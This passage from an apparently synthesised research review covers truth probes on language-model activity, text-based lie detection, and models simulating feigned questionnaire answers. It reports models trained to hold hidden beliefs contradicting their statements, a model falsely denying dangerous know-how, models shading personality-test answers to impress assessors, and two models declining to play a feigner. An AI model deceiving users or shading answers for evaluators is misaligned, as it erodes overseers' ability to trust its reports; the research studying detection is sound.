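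| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's. But a probe could score well on this test just by detecting which prompt was used, so the researchers placed both answers under the character's prompt. After "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", for example, one reply was that the Moon landing was real and the other was that the government faked it.

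Several probes then did much worse. One, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), reads the model's activity while the model answers that question about its previous reply. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the false answer higher. The same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers inserted both answers under the assistant's prompt, so the drop wasn't simply due to inserting answers the model would not have given.

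### What the probes were following

When a prompt has a model speak as a mistaken character, the false answer is also the one the model is more likely to give, the one the character believes, and the one that follows the prompt. A probe that tracks any of these properties instead of truth will label false answers true and true answers false. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote a separate test for each property.

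In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, it gives the wrong answer to the next question a higher probability than the right one. Some probes still rank the right answer higher, but others do little better than chance.

The persona belief test introduces a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13 and rejects 42. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so both answers follow the instructions but only 13 matches her belief. A probe that tracks the speaker's belief would rank 13 above 42. Four of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99, while the one based on "Are you being deceptive?" ranked every false answer above every true one.

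Such a probe also can't detect whether Nora is lying. She thinks the answer is 13, so she is lying if she tells someone it is 42, hoping to be believed. A probe with a perfect score would still classify that lie as true, and it would classify 13, her honest but mistaken answer, as false.

The probes had the most trouble with the compliance test, in which the prompt demands a number in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The model replies with either "(13)", the right answer in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", a wrong answer in the right brackets. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 except the one about being deceptive, which tended to give reversed scores on other tests. Models learn in post-training both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two usually go together, and most of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

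The researchers trained their new probe on the chat-format statements in the second row of the table, plus questions where the true answer conflicts with an instruction. For example, a prompt might contain the instruction "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe learned to score "yes" as true even though the model gave "no" more than 99 percent of the probability. The researchers say the new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training to remove these confusions. Its score of 0.976 under the characters' prompts is more informative, because its training didn't include the characters.

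With the flat-earther's prompt in place, the new probe scored 0.992 on Llama, 0.854 on Gemma 3 and 0.998 on Gemma 4, so all three models' activity still distinguished the true answers from the false ones. The probe did worst on fictional characters. For the wizard, it scored 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3, perhaps because training text describes the wizarding world in such detail that its facts become hard to separate from real ones.

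The probe reads the model's activity at the end of a completed answer, so it may detect only an assessment of the finished answer. That wouldn't show that the model represented the truth while generating it. The researchers didn't test whether changing the activity along this direction would change the answers.

There are probably other confusions to find. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests and 1.000 when each answer had its own prompt, but it scored 0.171 when both answers were under the character's prompt. Something other than the three known properties must have caused the low score.

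### Playing a part and learning one

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared one-line prompts with heavier methods of creating a character, using Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model. The 15 characters were historical figures, such as Darwin, and typical people of past eras. The researchers wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

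They measured movement on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model stood by the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama after three kinds of further training.

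| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training the model to answer in character changed what it said much more than it changed the probe's truth readings. Prompts alone also left those readings almost unchanged. The trained model played its parts convincingly and identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, yet it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. When challenged on claims that were true both in the character's time and today, it stood by them 65 percent of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to any objection.

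Open Character Training goes further by training the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, and then training it on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, Llama was much more committed to the character's errors and more likely to deny modern facts that the character would have rejected.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. It moved the readings most, especially for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The comparison with the historical characters is inexact because the claims differed, but Sturgeon and colleagues also trained characters with the same method and amount of data, and the readings moved less for these.

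Within a character, the model was more likely to stand by statements with higher truth scores from the probe when challenged, but the correlation was modest, averaging 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement is. They also presented the statements as the user's words, and von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves it unclear whether the model would make those statements itself.

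Cooney's results suggest that trained falsehoods are harder to detect than prompted ones. Four detectors generally got better at detecting lies that models were prompted to tell as the models became more capable. But every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

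### When a conversation changes the reading

A model can also slip into a role gradually. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked truth readings in Gemma 3 27B as a conversation went on. At each point they added a question with its true answer, then the same question with its false answer, and calculated

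margin = Σ [score of true answer − score of false answer]

over all the questions. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the false answers look truer than the true ones.

In the first conversation, the model was told it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. The margin became negative within a few turns. The probe might only have been following the expected answer, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a better one on data that included opposite-day examples, much as von Klinski and colleagues later did with their obedience questions.

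The better probe still flipped in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's readings reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. Gemma had not written this conversation, so reading a role in the turns assigned to it was enough to cause these changes.

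Another experiment suggests that the model's lasting knowledge probably had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues had the model read an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, with the model in both roles. The readings switched each time the speaker changed. Lasting knowledge would hardly change with every turn, so the researchers think the readings reflect the role the model is playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even though they also contained false claims, perhaps because the model was telling a story rather than speaking as a character in it.

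These findings limit what we can conclude from the success of von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Both teams studied Gemma 3 27B and trained probes on cases where the instructions called for false answers, but von Klinski and colleagues' probe held up under a short prompt, while the other team's failed in a long conversation. The teams also read the model's activity at different tokens and asked different questions, some of which have disputed answers, such as whether a chatbot is conscious. Von Klinski and colleagues name testing their probe on long conversations as a next step, but nobody has done this yet.

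### The unreliable uncle

A failed probe is poor evidence that a model has lost a fact. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe mostly reversed the characters' true and false answers, but the new probe separated the same answers almost perfectly, so the model's activity still contained the information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar gap when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A standard probe trained on other kinds of lie scored about 0.14. A probe trained on half of these denials, using the model's activity after a question about whether it had been deceptive, scored about 0.95 on the other half. That probe may have relied on quirks of the dataset, but the activity contained something that the first probe did not detect.

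A successful probe doesn't show that the model believes anything. The first of Levinstein and Herrmann's two reasons is that a probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. On such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists". The test with Nora rules out the possibility that the probe tracks what the current speaker believes. The flat-earther example can't rule out common belief, because the roundness of the Earth is both true and widely accepted. Separating truth from common belief would require facts that most people get wrong.

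Their second reason would apply even to a probe that was always right. Imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Likewise, a probe might extract accurate answers from a model's activity even if the model itself never uses those answers.

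Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have no beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict words can't track truth, but evolution selected people for reproduction and they still track truth in some matters, because it helps. Whether models do so is a question for experiments. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what those experiments should look for. An internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

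- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and gives the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as a believer would, to decide what to write.

This answers the objection about the uncle, whose reversed tips fail the standard of use. It also weakens the objection about rival properties, since a property that matches truth on one list of facts is less likely to meet all four standards. The new probe does well on accuracy, and reasonably well on coherence and uniformity for the negated statements and 15 characters tested, but it has not been tested on use.

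Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a way to test whether a model uses its information about what is true. The model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that information. In a similar test, researchers could ask the flat-earther character to explain away ships that disappear below the horizon. If the model uses the real shape of the Earth to decide what needs explaining, as a human liar would, its excuses should become less convincing when researchers push its activity for that fact towards false.

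Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also stay stable during a conversation. In Lampinen and colleagues' argument, the readings switched sides with each speaker. If a belief must stay stable, those readings are not the model's beliefs, even if they meet the other standards at every turn.

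## Recognising and writing human lies

Researchers can use a probe to look for a model's own false statements in its internal activity, but a model judging whether a person is lying has only the person's words, which an honest person might also have used. Psychologists and computer scientists tried to detect lies in written statements long before chatbots existed, so researchers can compare models with many earlier results. They have also begun to test whether models can write the way liars do.

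### Twenty-five years of lie detectors

Most lie detectors for text are classifiers trained on statements labelled as truthful or deceptive. Researchers turn each statement into numbers, such as how often it uses certain words, and fit a program that predicts the label from them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on such detectors from the past 25 years and combined the results of 3,653 detectors. Average accuracy is 74.4 percent when half of the statements are lies, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

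People who rely on their own judgement do little better than guessing, but psychologists who follow a strict method do almost as well as the detectors. Scoring statements by hand for features such as sensory detail is about 70 percent accurate, and interview techniques that make lying more mentally demanding are about 71 percent accurate. Because such different methods have similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent.

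Advances in language technology have barely raised accuracy. Models such as BERT, an early Google language model that researchers usually train further on labelled examples, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical methods. Large language models, which researchers mostly gave instructions without further training, were 1.2 points less accurate than the older methods. The review covers work published up to March 2025, so it leaves out the strongest current models.

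Detectors have to combine many cues because each one is weak. Suppose truths and lies differ by g standard deviations on some cue, and that the scores of both follow bell curves of the same width. The best cut-off then gives

accuracy = Φ(g/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An earlier analysis of single cues measured by word-counting software found an average g of 0.26, which gives 55.2 percent. Reaching 74.4 percent requires a g of about 1.31. Since k unrelated cues of equal strength have a combined strength of g√k, this would take about 25 unrelated cues. Real cues overlap, so each additional one helps less.

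Accuracy falls by 4.7 points on average when researchers test a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. They had run this test on only 24 percent of the detectors. Some drops were much larger, and detectors trained on false opinions have done no better than chance on false statements about people's plans.

Even 74 percent accuracy is too low for most screening. If 100 of 1,000 insurance claims contain lies, a detector that correctly classifies 74 percent of the dishonest claims and 74 percent of the honest ones will catch 74 dishonest claims and wrongly flag 234 honest ones.

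### How researchers know who lied

To train or test a detector, researchers need to know which statements are lies (the ground truth). They could verify this in only 36 of the 289 reports, about one in eight. For example, researchers can show people a video, ask some of them to describe it falsely, and compare every description with the video. In 110 reports, researchers told some people to lie and others to be truthful but couldn't check what they wrote. In another 75, researchers inferred who had lied from evidence such as a court's verdict or readers' impressions. A detector trained on readers' impressions learns what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to who is lying.

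Bad labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a detector that is right 80 percent of the time will seem right only 74 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A detector may look better than it is if the labels coincide with something irrelevant that is easy to detect. A quarter of the reports used collections of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A detector could do well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ, without learning anything about lying.

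Loconte and colleagues found that, compared with studies that could verify the ground truth, accuracy was 5.7 points higher in studies that told people to lie without checking whether they did, and 5.2 points lower in studies that relied on evidence such as verdicts. The average of 74.4 percent therefore partly reflects how researchers collected the statements.

### Asking a model who is lying

Researchers can also ask a language model whether a statement is a lie without first training it to detect lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 statements from hotel reviews, descriptions of friends, court trials and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception, and half of the prompts also included relevant passages from that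 theory's main publications. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 percent of the time, about as often as people usually are. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

The models judged 58.3 percent of the statements to be true. Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. If half of the statements were lies, these figures mean that the models accepted about 63 percent of the true statements and 54 percent of the lies.

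The choice of theory affected this bias much more than it affected accuracy. Models given a theory that liars avoid checkable details classified only 32 percent of the statements as true. Models given truth-default theory, according to which people are mostly honest and normally believe one another, classified 88 percent as true. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent for all seven theories.

Earlier models had a stronger truth bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people judged 59 to 64 percent of statements true, while the models judged 67 to 99 percent true, depending on the model and the instructions. Believing most statements is sensible in ordinary life, where most are honest, but Markowitz and Levine report that these models remained biased even after the researchers told them what share of the statements were lies.

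Models that reason in writing before they answer are somewhat less likely to judge a statement true. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which they judged 59.3 percent of statements true, compared with 71.0 percent for other models, although the difference varied between models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, still recognised truths well and lies poorly, and suggests that this comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people.

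The bias can also go the other way. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7 percent of statements about friends true, but judged more than three quarters of the people questioned about cheating to be lying. MSUToday (2025) reports that in one of the experiments the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths. The model may have associated interrogation with guilt because people interrogated in stories are often guilty.

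### Honest mistakes about camels

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) separates lying from factual error by counting an argument as deceptive if it goes against the writer's own belief, whether or not it is factually correct. In the improved version of the study, people in Germany and Britain read ten statements on five topics, chose one they strongly believed and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and another for its opposite, in random order. They expected their arguments to appear in a public forum and expected a bonus for a convincing one.

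One topic was what camels store in their humps. It is fat, though many people think it is water. This produces four kinds of argument.

| The writer believes | The writer argues for | Is the argument's claim correct? | Is the writer honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | Fat | Yes | Yes |
| Fat | Water | No | No |
| Water | Water | No | Yes |
| Water | Fat | Yes | No |

The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, four arguments, one of each kind, and asked whether each writer was being deceptive. Their instructions explained that writers could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. The model classified all four arguments as truthful. When a writer who believed the answer was water argued for fat, the model's stated reason was that the information was correct. When a writer who believed the answer was fat argued for water, the model accepted the false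 claim and praised the writer for correcting a misconception.

Mistral's explanations for its other mistakes followed a similar pattern. When it missed a lie in these arguments, its explanation often mentioned that the claims were accurate or that the writer was expressing a personal belief. When it labelled an honest argument as a lie, the most common explanation was that the argument misrepresented facts or science. If these explanations reflect how the model decided, it will tend to classify honest mistakes as lies and lies that contain accurate claims as honest. But a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, and Mistral also got the facts wrong in the camel examples.

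Other models were also biased towards believing the writer. Asking the smaller ones to reason step by step made them too suspicious, while the larger ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, stayed biased towards belief with or without this prompting. These are all older models, and the newest ones may do better.

It isn't clear that any reader could do much better with these arguments. Classifiers trained on them also performed close to chance, although a classifier of the same kind scored about 0.8 out of 1 on a collection of sincere and insincere opinions about moral issues. None of the linguistic cues the researchers measured was significantly related to deception in these arguments. The researchers suggest that someone arguing for a claim they don't believe uses the same techniques as any other persuasive writer. The writers were following instructions and had little to lose, so the result may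 not apply to a suspect inventing an alibi.

The models also had to guess each writer's belief from the argument alone. In the story about Jill's curtains, GPT-4 could work out what Lisa knew from the events described. The camel arguments describe no such events, so a model that fails on them might still distinguish a lie from an honest mistake if it knew what the speaker believed.

### Making a true story sound false

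Anyone who understands how liars write should be able to imitate them. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Llama 3.3 to rewrite short personal stories so that a lie detector would reverse its verdict. The detector was a small language model trained to tell true stories from invented ones, with 78 percent accuracy. The writers of the true stories had described events they remembered, and other people had invented the rest from short summaries of those events.

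Each person received one story that the detector had classified correctly and with high confidence, and Llama separately rewrote several hundred such stories. People and Llama had up to ten attempts per story, with the detector's new verdict and confidence shown after each. Each rewrite had to keep the story's meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length. Removing invalid attempts left results for 223 people and 278 stories rewritten by Llama. The table shows how often people and Llama succeeded, along with the results of two further tests of Llama.

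| Who rewrote the stories | Lies that passed as truth | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, one attempt, told only to paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People did about equally well at making lies pass as truth and making truth pass as lies. Llama was much better than people at the first but almost never succeeded at the second.

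The changes in wording help explain this. According to reality monitoring theory, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and fewer signs of thinking than imagined events do. People edited as if they knew this. They increased the share of words about thinking, such as "know" and "think", by 1.9 percentage points when they wanted a true story to sound false, and reduced it by 0.9 points when they wanted a false story to sound true. Llama reduced it in both cases, by 2.3 points for true stories and 1.4 points for false ones. It also made both kinds of story harder to read, by roughly seven to nine school grades.

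One of the invented stories described a waffle breakfast with a niece. A person rewrote it in looser, plainer sentences, and the detector's classification changed from deceptive to truthful on the first attempt. Llama's first version was more polished and ended with a wish to "create lasting memories". The detector still classified it as deceptive, but by a small margin.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working model of how liars write, even if they can't put it into words, while Llama lacks one and defaults to sounding truthful. They suggest post-training may be responsible. It rewards honesty, which in practice often means factual accuracy, so the model may learn to equate deception with stating false facts. The rewritten stories had to keep their meaning, so a model that had learned this would have had nothing useful to change.

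Llama's usual style may be another part of the explanation. When Llama only paraphrased lies, they often passed as truth. It did better when it was trying to fool the detector, so it was also doing something more deliberate. Both instructions failed almost completely at making truths pass as lies. Either Llama hadn't learned how liars write, or it had but couldn't write in a less polished style. Showing it examples of real lies, or testing the base model, could help to tell which.

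The experiment used a single detector, so people may have exploited its weaknesses rather than general signs of lying. Llama was the best of three open models, none of which was given examples or special training. The "lies" were stories people invented at a researcher's request, so the results may reflect imagination more than deception. Lying also involves more than sounding like a liar. In Ackerman's game, some models could work out when a false statement would mislead an opponent, which doesn't require knowing how liars phrase things.

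Llama's success with lies may not carry over to other judges either. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo rewrote invented stories to sound true. Human and machine judges could no longer tell true stories from invented ones when the rewrites were tailored to them, but both still did better than chance when the rewrites were tailored to the other kind of judge.

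### Poor judges or faint traces

Detectors may have stopped improving because they have a poor grasp of how people lie, or because lies leave too little trace in the text for anyone to find. The two explanations make different claims about how accurate a perfect detector would be. If half of the statements are lies, its accuracy would be

½ + δ/2, where δ = ½ Σ |p(text | truth) − p(text | lie)|

and the sum covers all possible texts. If liars and honest people write exactly the same things with the same frequency, δ is 0 and nobody can beat a coin toss. If they never write the same thing, δ is 1 and a perfect detector is always right. Detectors that understand liars poorly fall short of this limit, while faint traces lower the limit itself. Nobody can calculate δ for real statements, because almost every statement of any length is unique, so the evidence is indirect.

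Some of the evidence shows that judges of deception miss information in the statements. Kleinberg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who judged directly whether statements were deceptive were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. When people rated only how detailed the statements were, and the researchers treated the more detailed ones as true, accuracy rose to between 65 and 70 percent. Language models can miss information too. GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model scored at least 0.75 on the opinions about moral issues when Velutharambath and colleagues showed them labelled examples similar to the statement in question, and did worse without examples. However, the models may have learned patterns specific to that collection rather than anything general about lying.

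The best evidence for faint traces comes from lies mixed with truth. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write two accounts of something that had happened to them, one true and one with lies that would gain them something, in either order. One person described a car crash on the way home with their mother and dog. The false version, meant to get more money from the claim, keeps the journey, the dog and the other driver who ignored a stop sign, but adds that the mother badly hurt her leg. On average, lies made up about a third of the words in the false versions. Nearly half of the lies drew on the writer's own experiences, so even the false parts could contain realistic detail.

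The best detector, a Llama model trained on these accounts, was right 64 percent of the time. Another detector had been right 79 percent of the time when most of the lies were invented from start to finish, but only 56 percent of the time here. It still recognised 76 percent of the true accounts, close to its earlier 81 percent, but only 35 percent of the false ones, down from 78 percent. If the problem had just been unfamiliar data, it should have become worse at recognising true accounts as well. The Llama model was also right more often about accounts that contained more lies. Most studies in Loconte and colleagues' review used wholly invented statements, so the average of 74.4 percent probably overstates how well detectors would do with everyday lies.

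Extra information might help models detect lies when the wording gives little away. Truth-default theory holds that evidence and confessions are the best ways to catch a liar, and most of these experiments provide neither. *To Tell The Truth* (2023) tested models on transcripts of a television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. The models received a sworn statement of the facts about that person and the contestants' answers to questions. The best model identified the right contestant in 59 of 150 games, three fewer than the human judges, who could also see and hear the contestants. Random guessing would have got about 50 right. The extra facts gave the model little advantage, but models have improved greatly since 2023 and may now make better use of them.

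Each explanation probably accounts for part of the problem. When researchers simply ask models whether an account is a lie, the models are right about 55 percent of the time, well below trained detectors, so they seem to miss some of the evidence in the text. For detectors trained on many examples, the more likely limit is that lies leave only faint traces, especially when most of a false account is true. A better understanding of liars could still help a model predict lies from the situation, such as what a person stands to gain and what the listener can check.

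## Simulating false answers in questionnaires, surveys and cheating experiments

Llama's polished prose may be part of the reason it couldn't make a true story sound false. Prose style doesn't matter in a questionnaire, because someone exaggerating an injury only has to choose numbers, and so does a language model answering as that person. Researchers also have thousands of completed forms from real people, so they can check whether a model's false answers look like human ones.

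### What a persona can carry

Developers use language models as simulated psychiatric patients to train counsellors and to test AI therapists. Clinicians usually judge these simulated patients by whether their transcripts sound plausible. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares their questionnaire answers with real people's, item by item. One comparison includes people who pretended to be injured, so it can test whether models imitate patients the way people do.

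The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, lists nine symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, low mood and trouble concentrating. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. The researchers had answers from 41,714 American adults, and they asked 17 models to fill in the form as a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression.

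Such a short description limits how much the simulated patients can differ from one another. If Π is the persona, meaning the description that the model receives, and X̂ is the set of nine answers X̂₁ to X̂₉ that it gives, then

H(X̂) ≤ I(Π; X̂) + Σₖ H(X̂ₖ | Π) ≤ H(Π) + Σₖ H(X̂ₖ | Π).

H measures uncertainty in bits, and I(Π; X̂) is the information about the persona that reaches the answers. The researchers call this limit an information budget. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model gives different answers for the same persona. A persona that specifies one of four severities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Even a model that used this information perfectly could sort its patients into only four groups, and any differences within a group would come from chance.

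Chance adds little variation to the models' answers. Across a model's forms for the same severity, the uncertainty of a single answer averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same totals. The maximum for four answer options is 2 bits. At 0.29 bits per answer, a nine-answer form has at most 2.6 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to about six equally likely forms. The same calculation gives about 97 forms for the most varied model and about 1,300 to 12,500 for people.

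A longer description can carry more information. A set of 400 different client histories carries up to log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently, but the models still produced identical answers for many of them.

### The average patient

The budget limits how much the answers vary but doesn't determine what they are. To explain the answers themselves, the researchers propose the average-patient hypothesis, which holds that the model gives each symptom the level it predicts for a typical patient with that illness and severity. Every item on the PHQ-9 is a core symptom of depression, so the model can give all nine the same level. "Moderate" suggests a 2 on each item, for a total of 18, but moderate depression on the PHQ-9 means a total between 10 and 14.

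| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 band | Total if every item gets the typical level | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | – | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The mistake is to apply a word for the whole illness, such as "moderate", to each symptom. Two patients with the same total can have quite different symptoms. A real person might reach a moderate total of 12 by sleeping badly and feeling exhausted nearly every day, having three other symptoms on more than half the days, and not having the remaining four at all.

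The hypothesis also predicts that the forms will be nearly identical. If each answer departs from its typical level at most 5 percent of the time, all nine answers are at their typical levels at least 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55 percent of the time. Real models are less regular. When the researchers asked about one symptom at a time, the most likely answer was the predicted level for 63 to 85 percent of the items.

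Some totals may have been high because the models read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, for which clinicians usually require a total of at least 10. But when the researchers removed the severity word and described only a mild effect on daily life, the two models they tested still scored above the mild band in 94 and 98 percent of their responses.

High totals can't explain the other differences, because the researchers compared each simulated patient with real people who had the same total. Among real people with totals from 15 to 24, 10 to 15 percent of answers were "not at all", compared with at most 4.5 percent of the models' answers. Excluding the item on suicidal thoughts, at least 99 percent of the models' forms reported every symptom, compared with about half of real people's forms. The forms of two real people with the same total also differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two forms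 from the same model.

Models don't say yes to everything, though. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, they reported fainting in 21 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for people with the same total scores. A typical patient isn't expected to faint, so the typical level for that item would be zero. The same hypothesis therefore explains why models report too many of the common symptoms and too few of the unusual ones.

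Making the answers more random doesn't fix this. When the researchers added enough noise to make the simulated patients as varied as real ones, the pattern of which symptoms occur together became even less realistic. For example, among people with the same total score, poor sleep tends to go with fatigue, but the models barely reproduced this link even without the added noise.

A uniform set of patients is also a poor test for the programs that interview them. In simulated interviews, nearly every patient appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. A program that always reported every symptom would have scored as well on these patients as one that used their answers.

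### Students who faked an injury

For the comparison with feigning, the researchers used an existing study in which university students rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 0, "not at all", to 4, "extremely". Of the students, 69 were injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were instructed to feign. The experimenters told the feigners that an injury would earn them a tuition deduction they weren't entitled to, and that nobody would ever find out.

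The 17 models first played a genuinely injured student, so they were imitating a patient, as the feigners were. People with high totals naturally have fewer zeros, so the researchers compared each group with genuine patients who had the same totals or the nearest available.

| Who filled in the form | "Not at all" answers | "Not at all" answers of genuine patients with the same totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
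| Uninjured students answering honestly | 55.4% | 56.2% | 0.99 |
| Students told to feign | 27.9% | 31.2% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a patient (the highest ratio of any model) | 3.2% | 8.6% | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a patient | 3.2% | 17.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 as a patient | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.00 |

People faking an injury answered "not at all" for almost as many symptoms as genuine patients did, and the small difference could be due to chance. However, a second analysis that also accounted for which symptoms were being rated found that people faking gave this answer somewhat less often than patients. In both analyses, every model differed more from the genuine patients than the people faking did.

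The comparison shows that the models' answers differ from human ones, but it is weaker evidence that feigners have a good model of a patient's mind. The honest uninjured students also matched genuine patients with the same totals, and they weren't imitating anyone. People seem to fill in such forms unevenly whatever they are trying to do. For example, a feigner who sleeps well may leave the sleep item at zero without thinking about how patients answer.

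The models also played the feigner, with the same tuition deduction as a reward. Fifteen of the 17 had a higher total and a larger share of "extremely" answers than when they played a genuine patient. GPT-5-mini raised its total by 29 points on a scale of 0 to 80 and answered "extremely" far more often. Human feigners, by contrast, averaged about 3 points lower than genuine patients, which could be chance, and answered "extremely" less often.

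The feigners simulated by the models resembled the popular idea of a faker more than they resembled the students who actually faked. This may be because text about feigning mostly describes people who exaggerated, since they are the ones clinicians catch. Clinical tests for feigning look for rare symptoms and implausible severity. One such index flagged 12 percent of the genuinely injured students and only 5 percent of the feigners, so a writer who relied on it would be misled about these feigners. Nobody has tested whether such text causes the models' exaggeration.

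Two models may have behaved differently for another reason, an unwillingness to commit the fraud even in a role. GPT-5.4-mini answered as if it were uninjured in 22 of its 59 attempts at feigning injury. GPT-5-mini did so when it reasoned before answering, and its total score was then 37 to 55 points lower than when it played a patient. If the models were unwilling, these answers reflect the assistant's own standards instead of the behaviour it was supposed to imitate, and they are weak evidence of how well the model can predict a feigner.

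The comparison uses little human data. It relies on one study with 39 feigners, and only 14 to 24 different genuine patients had total scores close enough to match each model's. The finding that models vary too little has much broader support, because it held for all seven questionnaires on which the researchers could measure it.

### Looking good and looking bad

Feigning makes people look worse than they are, and social desirability bias makes them look better. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested whether models adjust their answers in both directions. They gave seven models about 1,000 multiple-choice situations for each of three traits, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Two of the four options in each situation showed the trait, and a model's score was the share of its answers that showed the trait.

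Each model first answered the questions after being told that its answers were private and would not be judged. It then answered them again under prompts that described a situation without saying how to respond. In one, the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and in another, a court would use it to decide on the model's "readiness" for reintegration into society. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in these situations, especially for the job. They had inferred from the description alone which answers would make a good impression.

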